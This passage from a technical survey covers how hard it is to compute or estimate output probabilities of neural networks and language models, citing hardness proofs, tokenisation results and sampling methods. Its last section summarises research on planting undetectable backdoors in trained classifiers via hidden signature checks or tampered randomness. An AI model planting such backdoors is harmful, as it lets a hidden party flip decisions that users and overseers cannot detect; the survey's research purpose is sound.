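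Williams argues by contradiction. If all NEXP problems had small circuits, then even an exponentially long solution could be described by a small circuit that computes any requested bit of it. We could guess this circuit and test the solution with random spot checks, using a proof format in which correct solutions always pass and wrong ones often fail. Estimating how often the checks pass is an instance of CAPP. A CAPP algorithm faster than exhaustive search would therefore let us solve every problem of a certain difficulty in less time, contradicting a known theorem that nondeterministic algorithms can solve more problems when given more time.

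A better deterministic estimator may be hard to find, because it would imply a lower bound that has resisted proof for decades. Researchers believe that lower bound is true, so the implication isn't evidence that no such estimator exists. *Towards NEXP versus BPP?* shows that even a deterministic heuristic that barely beats exhaustive search, and succeeds only rarely on circuits drawn from a simple distribution, would be enough to separate NEXP from BPP.

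#### Estimators for small threshold circuits

Deterministic estimators with proven guarantees exist for restricted networks. The best understood case is a single threshold neuron with binary inputs. *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (Tell, 2017) describes a generator by Gopalan, Kane and Meka, which produces one fixed list of test inputs that works for every such neuron. Its seed length is close to log(n/ε) for n inputs and error ε, so trying all the seeds takes only slightly more than polynomial time. The deterministic knapsack algorithm is faster and gives a small relative error, but unlike the generator, it requires the neuron's weights.

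The results are much weaker for deeper networks. According to Tell, no known deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish an acceptance probability of at least 2/3 from one of at most 1/3, even for CNF formulas. Williams cites an algorithm by Luby and Velickovic that does this in slightly more than polynomial time. The clause networks from the hardness proofs can therefore be handled in close to polynomial time if additive error is allowed.

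Tell's own algorithm takes a circuit of threshold neurons that gives the same output on almost all inputs, and finds that output in time n^O((log log n)²). The circuit can have any constant depth d, but at most n^(1+2^(−10d)) wires, which is only slightly more than the number of inputs. Tell shows that a similar algorithm for n^(1+O(1/d)) wires would lead to a new lower bound for threshold circuits of every polynomial size. Chen and Tell (2018), in *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits "Just Beyond" Known Lower Bounds*, prove that very mild improvements would be enough.

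In *Fooling Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2021) removed the restriction to nearly constant circuits. Their generator works for circuits of depth d with n inputs and n^(1+δ) wires, where δ is at most 100^(−d), and its seed has length O(n^(1−δ)). It was the first generator of its kind for depths above 2. But for depth 2 and 1,000 inputs, it covers only circuits with barely more than 1,000 wires, while a single fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons has a million. The seed is also almost as long as the input, so trying every seed is no faster in practice than trying every input.

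Many of these methods fix most of the input bits at random and leave the rest free. A threshold neuron then usually becomes nearly constant, because the few free bits can rarely push its sum across the threshold. *A Polynomial Restriction Lemma with Applications* (Kabanets, Kane and Lu, 2017) proves this for neurons that apply a threshold to a polynomial of the inputs. If each bit stays free with probability r, the chance that such a neuron remains far from constant is about √r, up to logarithmic factors for a fixed degree. The paper uses this result to prove lower bounds and also gives a version that needs far fewer random bits. *Satisfiability and Derandomization for Small Polynomial Threshold Circuits* (Kabanets and Lu, 2018) covers exact and approximate counting for small circuits of these neurons. Its exact counting algorithm is randomized but never wrong, and it is faster than exhaustive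 search.

Most recently, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) gives a deterministic estimator for depth-2 circuits with up to n^(2.5−ε) threshold neurons, where n is the number of inputs. Earlier methods handled fewer than n^2. For 100 inputs, n^2.5 is 100,000 neurons, so the limit on size is no longer severe. However, the running time is 2^(n − n^Ω(ε)), only slightly faster than exhaustive search.

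This result depends on allowing an additive error, whereas the earlier algorithms counted the accepted inputs exactly. Chen and colleagues fix all but a few input bits. For most settings of the fixed bits, fewer than n^2 neurons can still change their output. The algorithm skips the other settings, which adds a small error to the estimate. An exact count could not skip them.

Deterministic estimators with proven guarantees fall far short of sampling on ordinary networks, even when allowed more compute. Randomness may not be necessary in principle, but every known way to prove that would also require progress on circuit lower bounds.

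### How the difficulty depends on the error

| Required answer | Network and inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | Any ReLU network, uniform bits | #P-hard |
| Additive error 2^(−n^c), for constant c above 0 | Any ReLU network, uniform bits | #P-hard |
| Additive error 1/n^c, random choices allowed | Any network, any inputs we can sample | Polynomial time, by sampling |
| Additive error 1/n^c, no random choices | Any ReLU network, uniform bits | Polynomial time if and only if PromiseBPP = P |
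| Constant additive error for an average output of unlimited size | Any ReLU network, uniform bits | #P-hard |
| Relative error r, for output probability p | Any network, any inputs we can sample | About 1/(p r²) samples |
| Small relative error, however small p is | Any ReLU network, uniform bits | NP-hard, but polynomial time with random choices and an NP oracle |
| Small relative error, output 1 | OR of ANDs, uniform bits | Polynomial time with random choices |
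| Small relative error, output 0 | OR of ANDs, uniform bits | NP-hard |
| Small relative error, either output | One threshold neuron, uniform bits | Polynomial time |
| Small relative error, output 1 | AND of threshold neurons, uniform bits | NP-hard |
| Small relative error, output 1 | AND of threshold neurons, uniform between 0 and 1 | Polynomial time with random choices |

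## How hard is it for text generated by a language model?

A language model generates text by sampling one token at a time, so the probability of any single text is easy to compute. But computing the probability that the generated text has a certain property is #P-hard in general, even for very simple properties.

### One text and many texts

A language model draws each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far, until it draws a special stop token. This is called autoregressive generation. The probability of a complete text is a product with one factor per token:

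P(x1 x2 ... xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 given x1) × ... × P(xn given x1 ... x(n−1)).

If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 when their turn comes, the text has probability 0.01.

An event is a set of texts, and its probability is the sum of such products over the set. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, give the example of a text of fixed length that ends in the word "love", where the sum includes every possible beginning. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^141 texts of 30 tokens. Similarly, when a model reasons before it answers a question, the probability that it answers "yes" is a sum over every chain of reasoning it might write first.

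Some sums with exponentially many terms can still be computed in polynomial time. The next proof shows that no algorithm can do this for every case of the sum here unless every #P problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

### A model that writes truth assignments

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, turn any CNF formula with m variables into a small language model. Its vocabulary has five tokens: 0, 1, two filler tokens and the stop token. It generates text as follows:

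1. For the first m tokens, it writes 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever came before. Every string of m bits therefore has probability 2^(−m), and each string is a truth assignment.
2. It then checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. If it does, the next token is the stop token with probability 1, and the text has length m + 1.
3. If it doesn't, the model writes one of the two fillers with probability 1/2 each, and then stops. The text has length m + 2.

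The text has length m + 1 exactly when the bits satisfy the formula, so

P(length is m + 1) = number of satisfying assignments / 2^m.

The earlier example, (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x3), has four satisfying assignments out of eight, so the model stops after four tokens with probability 4/8. In general, anyone who can compute the exact probability that the output has a given length can solve #SAT. The reduction is fast because the model's description consists of little more than the formula, and each next-token probability takes polynomial time to compute.

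This proof needs only one filler token. The paper uses the second for another theorem, about finding the single most likely text. With two fillers, each text with a violating assignment has probability 2^(−m−1), half that of a text with a satisfying assignment. Finding the most likely text is therefore NP-hard, because that text contains a satisfying assignment if there is one.

Small changes to the model cover the other events above. If the model writes "love" after a satisfying assignment and "hate" after any other, the probability that the text ends in "love" is the same fraction. If the model instead writes "yes" or "no", the m bits serve as the reasoning, and the fraction is the probability that the answer is "yes".

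Computing probabilities for generated text is also no harder than for the networks of the earlier sections, as long as all next-token probabilities are multiples of 2^(−k) for some k of polynomial size. A program can then draw each token with k coin tosses. The probability of an event over T tokens is the number of strings of kT tosses that produce the event, divided by 2^(kT). If the event is easy to check, counting those strings is a #P problem. Guaranteeing a small relative error is again NP-hard, because the length m + 1 has probability zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

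### Simple conditions, simple models

The condition in this proof is simple. The texts of a given length form a regular language, meaning that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise them while reading from left to right. Here the machine only counts tokens. Even a condition that needs only two states can be hard, since the text contains the first filler with probability (1 − p)/2, where p is the fraction of satisfying assignments. A machine can check for that token with one state for before it appears and one for after.

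The difficulty comes from the model, because its next token after m bits can depend on all of them. In a finite-state model, the next token depends only on which of a limited number of states the model is in. For example, suppose a model has the tokens a and b, and each step depends only on the last token. The first token is a or b, with probability 1/2 each. After a, the probabilities are 1/2 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/4 for stopping. After b, they are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for stopping.

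| Position | Probability that the token is a | Probability that it is b | Probability of stopping right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 7/32 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5/32 | 9/64 |

Each row can be computed from the one above it, because the model gives the same probabilities for what comes next after any text that ends in the same token, so those texts can share one entry. We get 9/64 as the probability of exactly three tokens before the stop, without listing the eight texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a model whose predictions depend only on the last token, 30 positions would take about 76 billion multiplications, instead of a sum over 10^141 texts. For a regular condition, the table also records the state of the machine that checks it. For the formula-checking model, the table would need up to 2^m columns, one for each assignment.

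Conditions on the beginning of a text are easy to handle for every autoregressive model. The probability that a text starts with given words, split into tokens in a given way, is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. To generate texts with that beginning, we start with those tokens and sample the rest from the model.

### Generating only texts that qualify

Users often want a text that meets a condition, such as a line of twelve syllables or a passage that fits between two existing ones. To draw from exactly the model's own distribution over qualifying texts, we can adjust each next-token probability as follows, where A is the condition:

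P(next token, given A) = P(next token) × P(A after adding that token) / P(A before adding it).

In the example formula, suppose the model has written 0 and the text must stop at length 4. The only satisfying strings that start with 0 are 010 and 011, so the second bit must be 1, but the unadjusted model writes 1 half the time. The expression for the adjustment contains event probabilities, which are #P-hard to compute. Practical systems for rhyme, metre and filling gaps avoid these probabilities. Pachet and Roy conclude that such systems generally sample from a distorted distribution and may never produce some valid texts.

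They also suggest that the theorem explains why language models often miss a required metre by one syllable. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about models built around hard formulas, and ordinary lines of verse need not contain such formulas. A sampler can also avoid computing the hard probabilities by generating complete texts and discarding those that don't meet the condition. The texts it keeps have exactly the right distribution, and if one line in twenty has twelve syllables, finding one takes about twenty attempts. This method becomes impractical only when the condition is rarely met.

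Another approach is to train a second model to write only qualifying texts, but it can't be exact in general. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) considers texts that consist of a formula followed by one of its satisfying assignments. Checking whether a text has this form is easy, but computing the next-token probabilities can require deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. From a formula F we can construct a formula F' with one extra variable at the front, whose solutions are the all-zeros assignment and every solution of F with a 1 in front. After F', the next bit can be 1 only if F is satisfiable. If all solutions of F' are equally likely and F has C solutions, the probability of a 1 is C/(C + 1), so we can also compute C from its exact value.

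No model that computes its next-token probabilities in polynomial time can therefore produce this distribution, unless P equals NP. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, Lin and colleagues also prove that no amount of training data or computing power would help, because the number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

### Reasoning before the answer

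The probability of a model's answer is much easier to compute if the model writes the answer before its reasoning. The probability of "yes" is then a single next-token probability, and we can ignore the explanation that follows because the probabilities of all possible explanations add up to 1. If the reasoning comes first, each chain of reasoning can lead to a different probability of "yes", so we have to add up these probabilities over all possible chains, weighting each by the probability of its chain.

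Lin and colleagues analyze models that generate hidden tokens, which the reader doesn't see. These tokens expand what a model can express only if they come before the visible text. With polynomially many of them, a model can assign positive probability to exactly the satisfiable formulas. Such a model generates text as easily as any other, but computing the probability of a given text is at least as hard as deciding whether that probability is positive, which is NP-complete.

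### One string, many tokenisations

Nearly all language models have a hidden variable of this kind, even without reasoning, because the same string can usually be split into tokens in many ways. The tokeniser for Llama 2, a model from 2023, splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model could also produce the word as "Tok", "en" and "s". The word's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all 52 possible tokenisations.

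Geh, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) that this sum is #P-hard to compute. For a Boolean formula with n variables and K clauses, their proof uses a string of n copies of "abc" followed by K copies of "d". The vocabulary is a, bc, ab, c and d, so each "abc" splits either into a and bc, meaning "true", or into ab and c, meaning "false". Each tokenisation of the string therefore represents a truth assignment to the variables.

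The model gives each assignment the same probability, 0.405^n, by choosing a or ab with probability 0.45 each and completing the block with probability 0.9. It then checks one clause for each d. The next token is d with probability extremely close to 1 if the tokenisation satisfies the clause, and at most 2^(−(n+K+1)) if it doesn't. Each satisfying assignment contributes almost exactly 0.405^n to the string's probability, and all the violating ones together contribute less than a quarter of that amount. Dividing the string's probability by 0.405^n and rounding therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments. For the example formula, the string is "abcabcabcdd" and its probability is about 4 × 0.405^3, or 0.27.

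In practice, people use the probability of one tokenisation, the "canonical" one that the tokeniser produces. This is a lower bound on the string's probability. Geh and colleagues tested three openly available models, Llama 2, Gemma and Mamba, and found that the canonical probability leaves out very little for most strings. For short strings, they could compute the sum over all tokenisations, and the canonical probability was practically equal to it. For longer strings, they estimated the sum by sampling tokenisations, and no estimate was meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. But they couldn't compute the true sum for these strings, so they would have missed any likely tokenisation that the sampler never drew.

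One exception is the word "tongueless" with a space in front. Gemma's canonical tokenisation splits it into three tokens, but this accounts for only 47 per cent of the word's probability, while a split into "tongue" and "less" accounts for 52 per cent. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenisation has a share of 0.0004, so using it alone underestimates the word's probability by a factor of 2,500. When the models generated text freely, the share of texts with canonical tokenisation fell as the texts grew longer, and most of the deviations were in code or in languages other than English.

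### Could a real transformer behave like this?

In both constructions, the only demanding step is checking the assignment against the formula. The other steps use only fair coin tosses and fixed rules. The proofs require only that the next-token function run in polynomial time, which is weaker than requiring it to be a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

A transformer can perform the check with very few layers, however, if the formula is in its weights. Each of its layers has an attention step, where every position takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions up to it, and a feedforward step, which applies a small ReLU network at each position separately. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors that real transformers add between steps, two layers are enough:

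1. In the first feedforward step, position i copies its bit into the i-th coordinate of a vector and leaves the others at zero. A neuron that computes ReLU(bit + 1 − 1) does this in coordinate i, and ReLU(bit + 0 − 1) gives zero elsewhere.
2. In the second attention step, the last position averages these vectors with equal weights. Multiplying by m gives it all m bits at once.
3. The second feedforward step has one neuron per clause, which outputs 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise, as in the clause networks of the #P-hardness proof.
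4. The output layer lowers the score of the stop token sharply for each violated clause.

The number of layers stays at two for every formula, while the width grows with the numbers of variables and clauses.

The formula can also be part of the text. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues describe a recurrent network that has one neuron for every possible three-literal clause. A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. As this one reads the formula, it switches on the neuron for each clause, and when it then reads the assignment, it switches off the neurons for the clauses that the assignment satisfies. If any neuron is still on at the end, the assignment doesn't satisfy the formula. A formula with 100 variables requires about 1.3 million neurons.

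If a model writes out the check as part of its reasoning, it needs even less computation per token. For each token it only has to look up a literal in the prompt, look up the variable's value and note whether the clause is satisfied yet. These tokens involve no random choice, so they don't affect the probability of the final "yes". We could even ask a present-day model in plain words to pick random truth values, check a formula and give a verdict. It wouldn't pick true and false with exactly equal probability, and it might make mistakes, so the probability of "yes" would no longer be exactly the number of solutions divided by 2^m. The proof as it stands doesn't apply to that model, but the errors don't give us a faster way to compute the probability.

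#### What softmax changes

Transformers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Lin and colleagues point out that softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Because of this, Geh and colleagues designed their model without the zeros and ones that Pachet and Roy's model relies on.

When permitted tokens score far enough above forbidden ones, the forbidden tokens' probabilities are so close to zero that rounding the result still gives the right count. For a formula with 300 variables, a difference of about 216 is enough. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of a forbidden token already rounds to exactly zero when the difference is above about 104. Many programs also give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero by discarding them before sampling.

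Smaller scores don't remove the hardness. Suppose the model writes the wrong verdict with a known probability of 0.01, which takes a score difference of less than 5. If p is the fraction of satisfying assignments, the probability of "yes" is 0.01 + 0.98p, so its exact value still gives p. This probability is now easy to approximate to within a small relative error, since it is never below 0.01. But if the model repeats its verdict 50 times, with an independent chance of error each time, the probability that all 50 are "yes" is at most 10^(−100) for an unsatisfiable formula with 300 variables, and at least 10^(−91) for a satisfiable one. Even an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable.

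### Models defined by a score

Some models assign a positive score s(x) to every configuration x instead of generating their output step by step. The probability of x is s(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the scores of all configurations. The ratio of two probabilities is easy to compute because Z cancels, but computing a single probability requires Z.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, studied one model of this type. A restricted Boltzmann machine has n visible units x and a layer of hidden units h, all with values 1 or −1. In the simplest version, the score of x is the sum of e^(h·Ax) over all settings of h, where A is a matrix of weights. The hidden units don't interact with each other, so this sum equals a product with one factor per hidden unit, e^t + e^(−t), where t is that unit's weighted sum of the visible units.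 This product is quick to compute. Z can't be computed this way, because it also sums over the 2^n settings of the visible units.

Long and Servedio proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the probability of a given configuration to within a factor of e^(Kn), for any constant K. The proof uses the largest value M that h·Ax can take, which Alon and Naor had shown is NP-hard to approximate to within some constant factor close to 1. With n hidden units, Z is a sum of 4^n terms, the largest of which is e^M, so Z lies between e^M and 4^n × e^M. If the weights are large, M is much larger than n, and even an estimate of Z that is off by a factor of e^(Kn) gives M with a small relative error. Since s(x) is easy to compute, an estimate of any single probability s(x)/Z gives such an estimate of Z.

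Sampling is hard too. Unless RP equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can draw configurations from approximately the right distribution for every such machine. Sampling therefore doesn't give the fast additive estimates for these models that it gives for language models. The proofs assume weights that grow faster than n, and Long and Servedio suggest that the weights of real machines may be smaller. Tosh (2015) found a restricted class of weights for which a standard sampling method works quickly.

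| Model | Probability of one visible output | Drawing a sample | Probability of a regular event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state model | Cheap product | Easy | Polynomial time |
| Autoregressive model, one fixed token sequence | Cheap product | Easy | #P-hard |
| Autoregressive model with hidden reasoning or several tokenisations | #P-hard | Easy | #P-hard |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine with large weights | NP-hard even within a factor e^(Kn) | Hard unless RP = NP | At least as hard as for one output |

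### What sampling delivers

Plain sampling works for generated text as it does for any network. If we can check whether the event occurs in a given text, the same 18,445 runs estimate its probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however long the texts are.

The network's own probabilities can make the estimate more precise. To estimate how often a model answers "yes" after reasoning, we can generate the reasoning, read off the probability that the next token is "yes", and average this probability over many runs. If it is close to one in a million after every chain of reasoning, a few runs are enough to estimate it, whereas counting actual answers would take millions of runs.

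Importance sampling extends this idea to earlier tokens. It draws texts from a different distribution, under which the event is more common, and multiplies each result by the ratio of the text's true probability to its probability under the new distribution. Both probabilities are products of next-token probabilities, so they take little compute. Take the model with tokens a and b again, and suppose we want the probability that it stops after exactly three tokens. We forbid the stop token until then, scale up the other tokens' probabilities to sum to 1, and record their total before scaling at each step. For the text "aab", that total is 3/4 after each a, and the probability of stopping after b is 1/2, so the run contributes 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.28. Every run gives a number between 0.06 and 0.28, where counting gives 0 or 1. The average is still 9/64, but the variance is about 31 times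 smaller.

Boyd (2024), in *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models*, used importance sampling to estimate how soon GPT-2 ends a sentence after a beginning such as "In my opinion", for up to 30 tokens. For the same amount of computation, the variance was six times smaller than with plain sampling. This improvement is useful, but it is equivalent to drawing six times as many samples, which isn't much help for an event with a probability of 10^(−12).

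The method doesn't help with Pachet and Roy's model. The stop token already has probability zero during the first m steps, so forbidding it changes nothing, and at the end each run gives 0 or 1 as before. To do better, the sampler would have to prefer bits that lead to a satisfying assignment. Geh and colleagues sample tokenisations with a similar method, which only rules out tokens that don't fit the string. They call it greedy and myopic because it also ignores where each choice leads.

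Sequential Monte Carlo looks further ahead by keeping a population of unfinished texts, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it can need a very large number of texts, and after a few steps a few of them often have almost all the weight. Their method replaces the sampling with an exact calculation in a simpler model. Starting from one complete text, they treat each token as independent of the others and use a linear function to approximate the network that scores the text. The probability that the text meets the condition then has a closed formula, which they use to adjust the choice of the next token. In their tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, more than 95 per cent of the resulting texts met the condition. This shows that the estimates steer the model in the right direction, but they could do so even if they were far from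 the true probabilities.

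## What do worst-case results say about typical networks?

The networks in the hardness proofs encode formulas in their weights, and randomly drawn networks almost never resemble them. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals, the first layer of the clause network has 300,000 weights, of which 297,000 are 0 and the rest are 1 or −1. If we draw each weight from a standard Gaussian, the probability that it is within 0.1 of its value in the clause network is at most 0.08, so the probability that all of them are is below 10^(−329,000). There are about 10^7,552 such formulas, and the probability of coming this close to any of their networks is still below 10^(−321,000).

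The #P-hardness theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that is fast and exact on nearly all random networks. But such an algorithm may not exist, since for some #P-hard problems, typical instances are about as hard as the worst ones.

### What an average-case guarantee contains

Bouland, Fefferman and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling*, give a definition that also fits neural networks. Let F be a distribution over networks M, let p(M) be the output probability of M, and let A(M) be an algorithm's estimate. The algorithm succeeds with error ε and failure rate δ if

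Pr(|A(M) − p(M)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where M is a random network from F.

The output probability p(M) averages over the inputs of a single network M, while the outer probability is over the choice of M. A worst-case guarantee has no outer probability because the error must be small for every M.

An average-case claim means little without the distribution, the error measure and the failure rate. If the allowed failure rate is 1 per cent, an algorithm may have arbitrarily large errors on a hard 1 per cent of the networks. Some work uses the mean squared error over F instead of a failure rate. If the mean squared error is at most s^2, the error exceeds 10s on at most 1 per cent of the networks.

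A guarantee also stays with its distribution. If the probability of every event differs by at most η between two distributions, moving from one to the other raises the failure rate by at most η. Otherwise the guarantee may be worthless after the move. Three sources of networks are easy to confuse:

- **Random weights.** The distribution has a formula, for instance independent Gaussians, so theorems about it are possible.
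- **Gradient descent.** Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data. The result is still random, but nobody has a usable formula for its distribution, and it can be far from the initial one.
- **An adversary.** Someone picks the network, possibly knowing which estimator it will face. An adversary can simply write down a clause network, so only a worst-case guarantee is safe.

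### From the worst case to the average case

Computing the permanent of a matrix is #P-hard, as mentioned earlier. In 1991 Richard Lipton showed that an algorithm for most n by n matrices would give one for all of them. His argument uses arithmetic modulo a prime q, where only the remainder after division by q counts. To find the permanent of a particular matrix Y:

1. Draw a uniformly random matrix X and let A(t) = Y + tX.
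2. For each t other than 0, A(t) is itself a uniformly random matrix, whatever Y is. An algorithm that works on most matrices therefore probably works on A(t).
3. The permanent is a sum of products of n entries, so the permanent of A(t) is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, and n + 1 values determine it.
4. Run the algorithm on A(1), ..., A(n + 1), reconstruct the polynomial and evaluate it at t = 0, which gives the permanent of Y.

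For example, let q be 11, let Y have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let X have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The permanents of A(1), A(2) and A(3) are 33, 70 and 121, which are 0, 4 and 0 modulo 11. For any polynomial f of degree 2, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives −12, which is 10 modulo 11. Computing the permanent of Y directly also gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

If the algorithm fails on at most a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of all matrices, all n + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3. This follows from adding up the failure probabilities, which is valid even though the matrices A(t) depend on each other. With error correction, as Bouland and colleagues recount, the algorithm only needs to succeed on slightly more than 3/4 of all matrices, and later work lowered this fraction to one over a polynomial in n. So the problem remains hard for random matrices.

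#### Random quantum circuits

Bouland and colleagues extended the argument to computing the probability that a random quantum circuit outputs a given string, a problem closer to this report's subject. The circuit applies m gates, each chosen at random, to n quantum bits, and measuring those bits gives a random string of n bits.

This probability is a polynomial of degree 2m in the entries of the gates, but Lipton's line Y + tX can't be used here, because gates are unitary matrices and the sum of two unitary matrices is usually not unitary. Bouland and colleagues instead multiply each gate of the hard circuit by a random gate and then undo a fraction θ of that random gate. At θ = 1 this gives the hard circuit, and for tiny θ the circuit looks random. Undoing a fraction of a gate involves an exponential function of θ, which they replace with the first K terms of its Taylor series. The probability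 is then a polynomial of degree 2mK in θ, and its values at small θ determine its value at 1.

They conclude that computing 8/9 of these probabilities exactly is #P-hard. Strictly, the result applies to the slightly altered circuits that the Taylor series produces.

Extending average-case hardness to approximate answers is difficult because extrapolation magnifies errors. If we know a polynomial of degree d to within a small error on the interval from 0 to Δ, the error at 1 can be about (1/2)(4/Δ)^d times larger. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, that factor is 5 × 10^25. Proofs of average-case hardness therefore cover only very small additive errors. *Noise and the frontier of quantum supremacy* (2021) and *Quantum supremacy and hardness of estimating output probabilities of quantum circuits* (Kondo, Mori and Movassagh, 2021) proved hardness for errors of about 2^(−O(m log m)). *Average-case hardness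 of estimating probabilities of random quantum circuits* (Krovi, 2022) raised the error to 2^(−O(m)), with hardness for a counting class related to #P.

A typical string has probability around 2^(−n), so a useful hardness result would have to allow errors of nearly that size. *Tight bounds on the convergence of noisy random circuits* (2021) describes such a result as a conjecture, and *Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling* (2026) still assumes it without proof.

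#### Do neural networks have the same structure?

Lipton's argument requires a path from any hard instance to random-looking ones, along which the answer is a polynomial of low degree. ReLU networks have such a path because we can add weight matrices freely, but the answer along it is not a polynomial, even for a single neuron. With Gaussian inputs, the average output of ReLU(x1 + t·x2) is √((1 + t²)/(2π)).

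Replacing ReLU with a polynomial doesn't help either. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best polynomial of degree d approximates ReLU with an error of about 0.14/d, so reducing the error to 2^(−n) requires a degree exponential in n. The Taylor series in the quantum proof works because its error shrinks faster than exponentially in K.

The argument does work for networks whose neurons square their input. Such a network can multiply, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2, so it can check a formula. For 1,000 clauses of three literals, 12 hidden layers are enough, with two to evaluate the clauses and ten to multiply the results together. The sum of the outputs over all bit inputs is then a polynomial of degree at most 2^13 − 1 = 8,191 in the weights. If the weights are uniformly random modulo a large prime, Lipton's steps still apply, and computing this sum exactly is as hard for most weights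 as for the worst ones. But no one trains networks with such arithmetic, and using real-valued weights would magnify errors again. Random ReLU networks don't give such a polynomial, so this method can't prove that the problem is hard for them, but it may still be hard.

### Networks that hide a pseudorandom string

Cryptography provides families of networks that are hard on average, without the need for interpolation. Let G be a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator that stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits. Secure means that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell G's outputs from truly random strings noticeably better than by guessing. For each fixed 2n-bit string y, there is a network that outputs 1 on input x exactly when G(x) = y.

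If y is G's output on a random seed, that seed makes the network output 1, so the output probability is at least 2^(−n). If y is uniformly random, the output probability is almost certainly zero, because G can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings.

Suppose we toss a coin to decide which kind of y to use, and an estimator has relative error below 1 on all but a fraction δ of the resulting networks. We can then guess that y came from G if the estimate is positive, and that y was random if the estimate is zero. This guess is right with probability at least 1 − δ − 2^(−n). Since G is secure, a guess based on a fast estimator can't be right noticeably more than half the time, so the estimator must fail on about half of the networks.

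The argument also works when the probability is never exactly zero. Suppose we add 20 input bits and make the network also output 1 when all its input bits are 0. The probability is then 2^(−n−20) for nearly every random y, and still at least 2^(−n) for a y from G. Even an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand is enough to distinguish the two cases.

Additive error remains easy. Always answering zero is typically off by only about 2^(−n).

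#### How small these networks can be

Oded Goldreich proposed a generator G in which each output bit depends on only a few randomly chosen input bits. In one version, each output bit equals a XOR b XOR c XOR (d AND e), where a, b, c, d and e are input bits and XOR is addition modulo 2. For each bit of a target output y, 16 of the 32 settings of these five bits give the wrong value. Each wrong setting can be ruled out by its own clause of five literals, so the condition G(x) = y is a CNF formula with 16 clauses per output bit. With 1,000 input bits and 2,000 output bits, the formula has 32,000 clauses, and its clause network has two hidden layers and 32,001 neurons.

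*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if each output bit of a generator depends on a constant number of input bits, a ReLU network of constant size can compute that bit. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried to train neural networks to distinguish the five-bit generator's output from random bits, but failed. This is weak evidence that the generator is secure, since a better attack might exist.

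Stronger evidence comes from proofs that whole families of algorithms, including algebraic and statistical ones, can't break such generators. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, define security against an attacker who sees which input bits feed each output bit. The argument above needs this definition because the network's weights reveal those connections. They cite Benny Applebaum's proof that generators with outputs much longer than their seeds exist if certain functions of this type are hard to invert. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) also credits him with generators whose output length is proportional to the seed length, which is enough for doubling.

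This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but it implies that the problem is hard for typical networks in a family that anyone can sample. The family is artificial, however. Independent Gaussian weights would almost never produce one of its networks, and nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce one either.

### Undetectable backdoors

Backdoors connect this kind of hardness to training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the company can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The paper's example is a bank's loan classifier, where changing the last digits of the requested amount gets the loan approved.

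A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can detect it by querying the network, and white-box undetectable if none can detect it even with access to all the weights.

The black-box construction works for any classifier. The altered classifier treats part of the input as a message and the rest as a digital signature, and it changes its answer if the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. However, anyone who reads the weights may recognise the part that checks signatures.

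The white-box constructions cover networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For cosine neurons, detecting the tampering is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For ReLU neurons, the proof assumes that finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data is hard.

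#### What follows for estimation

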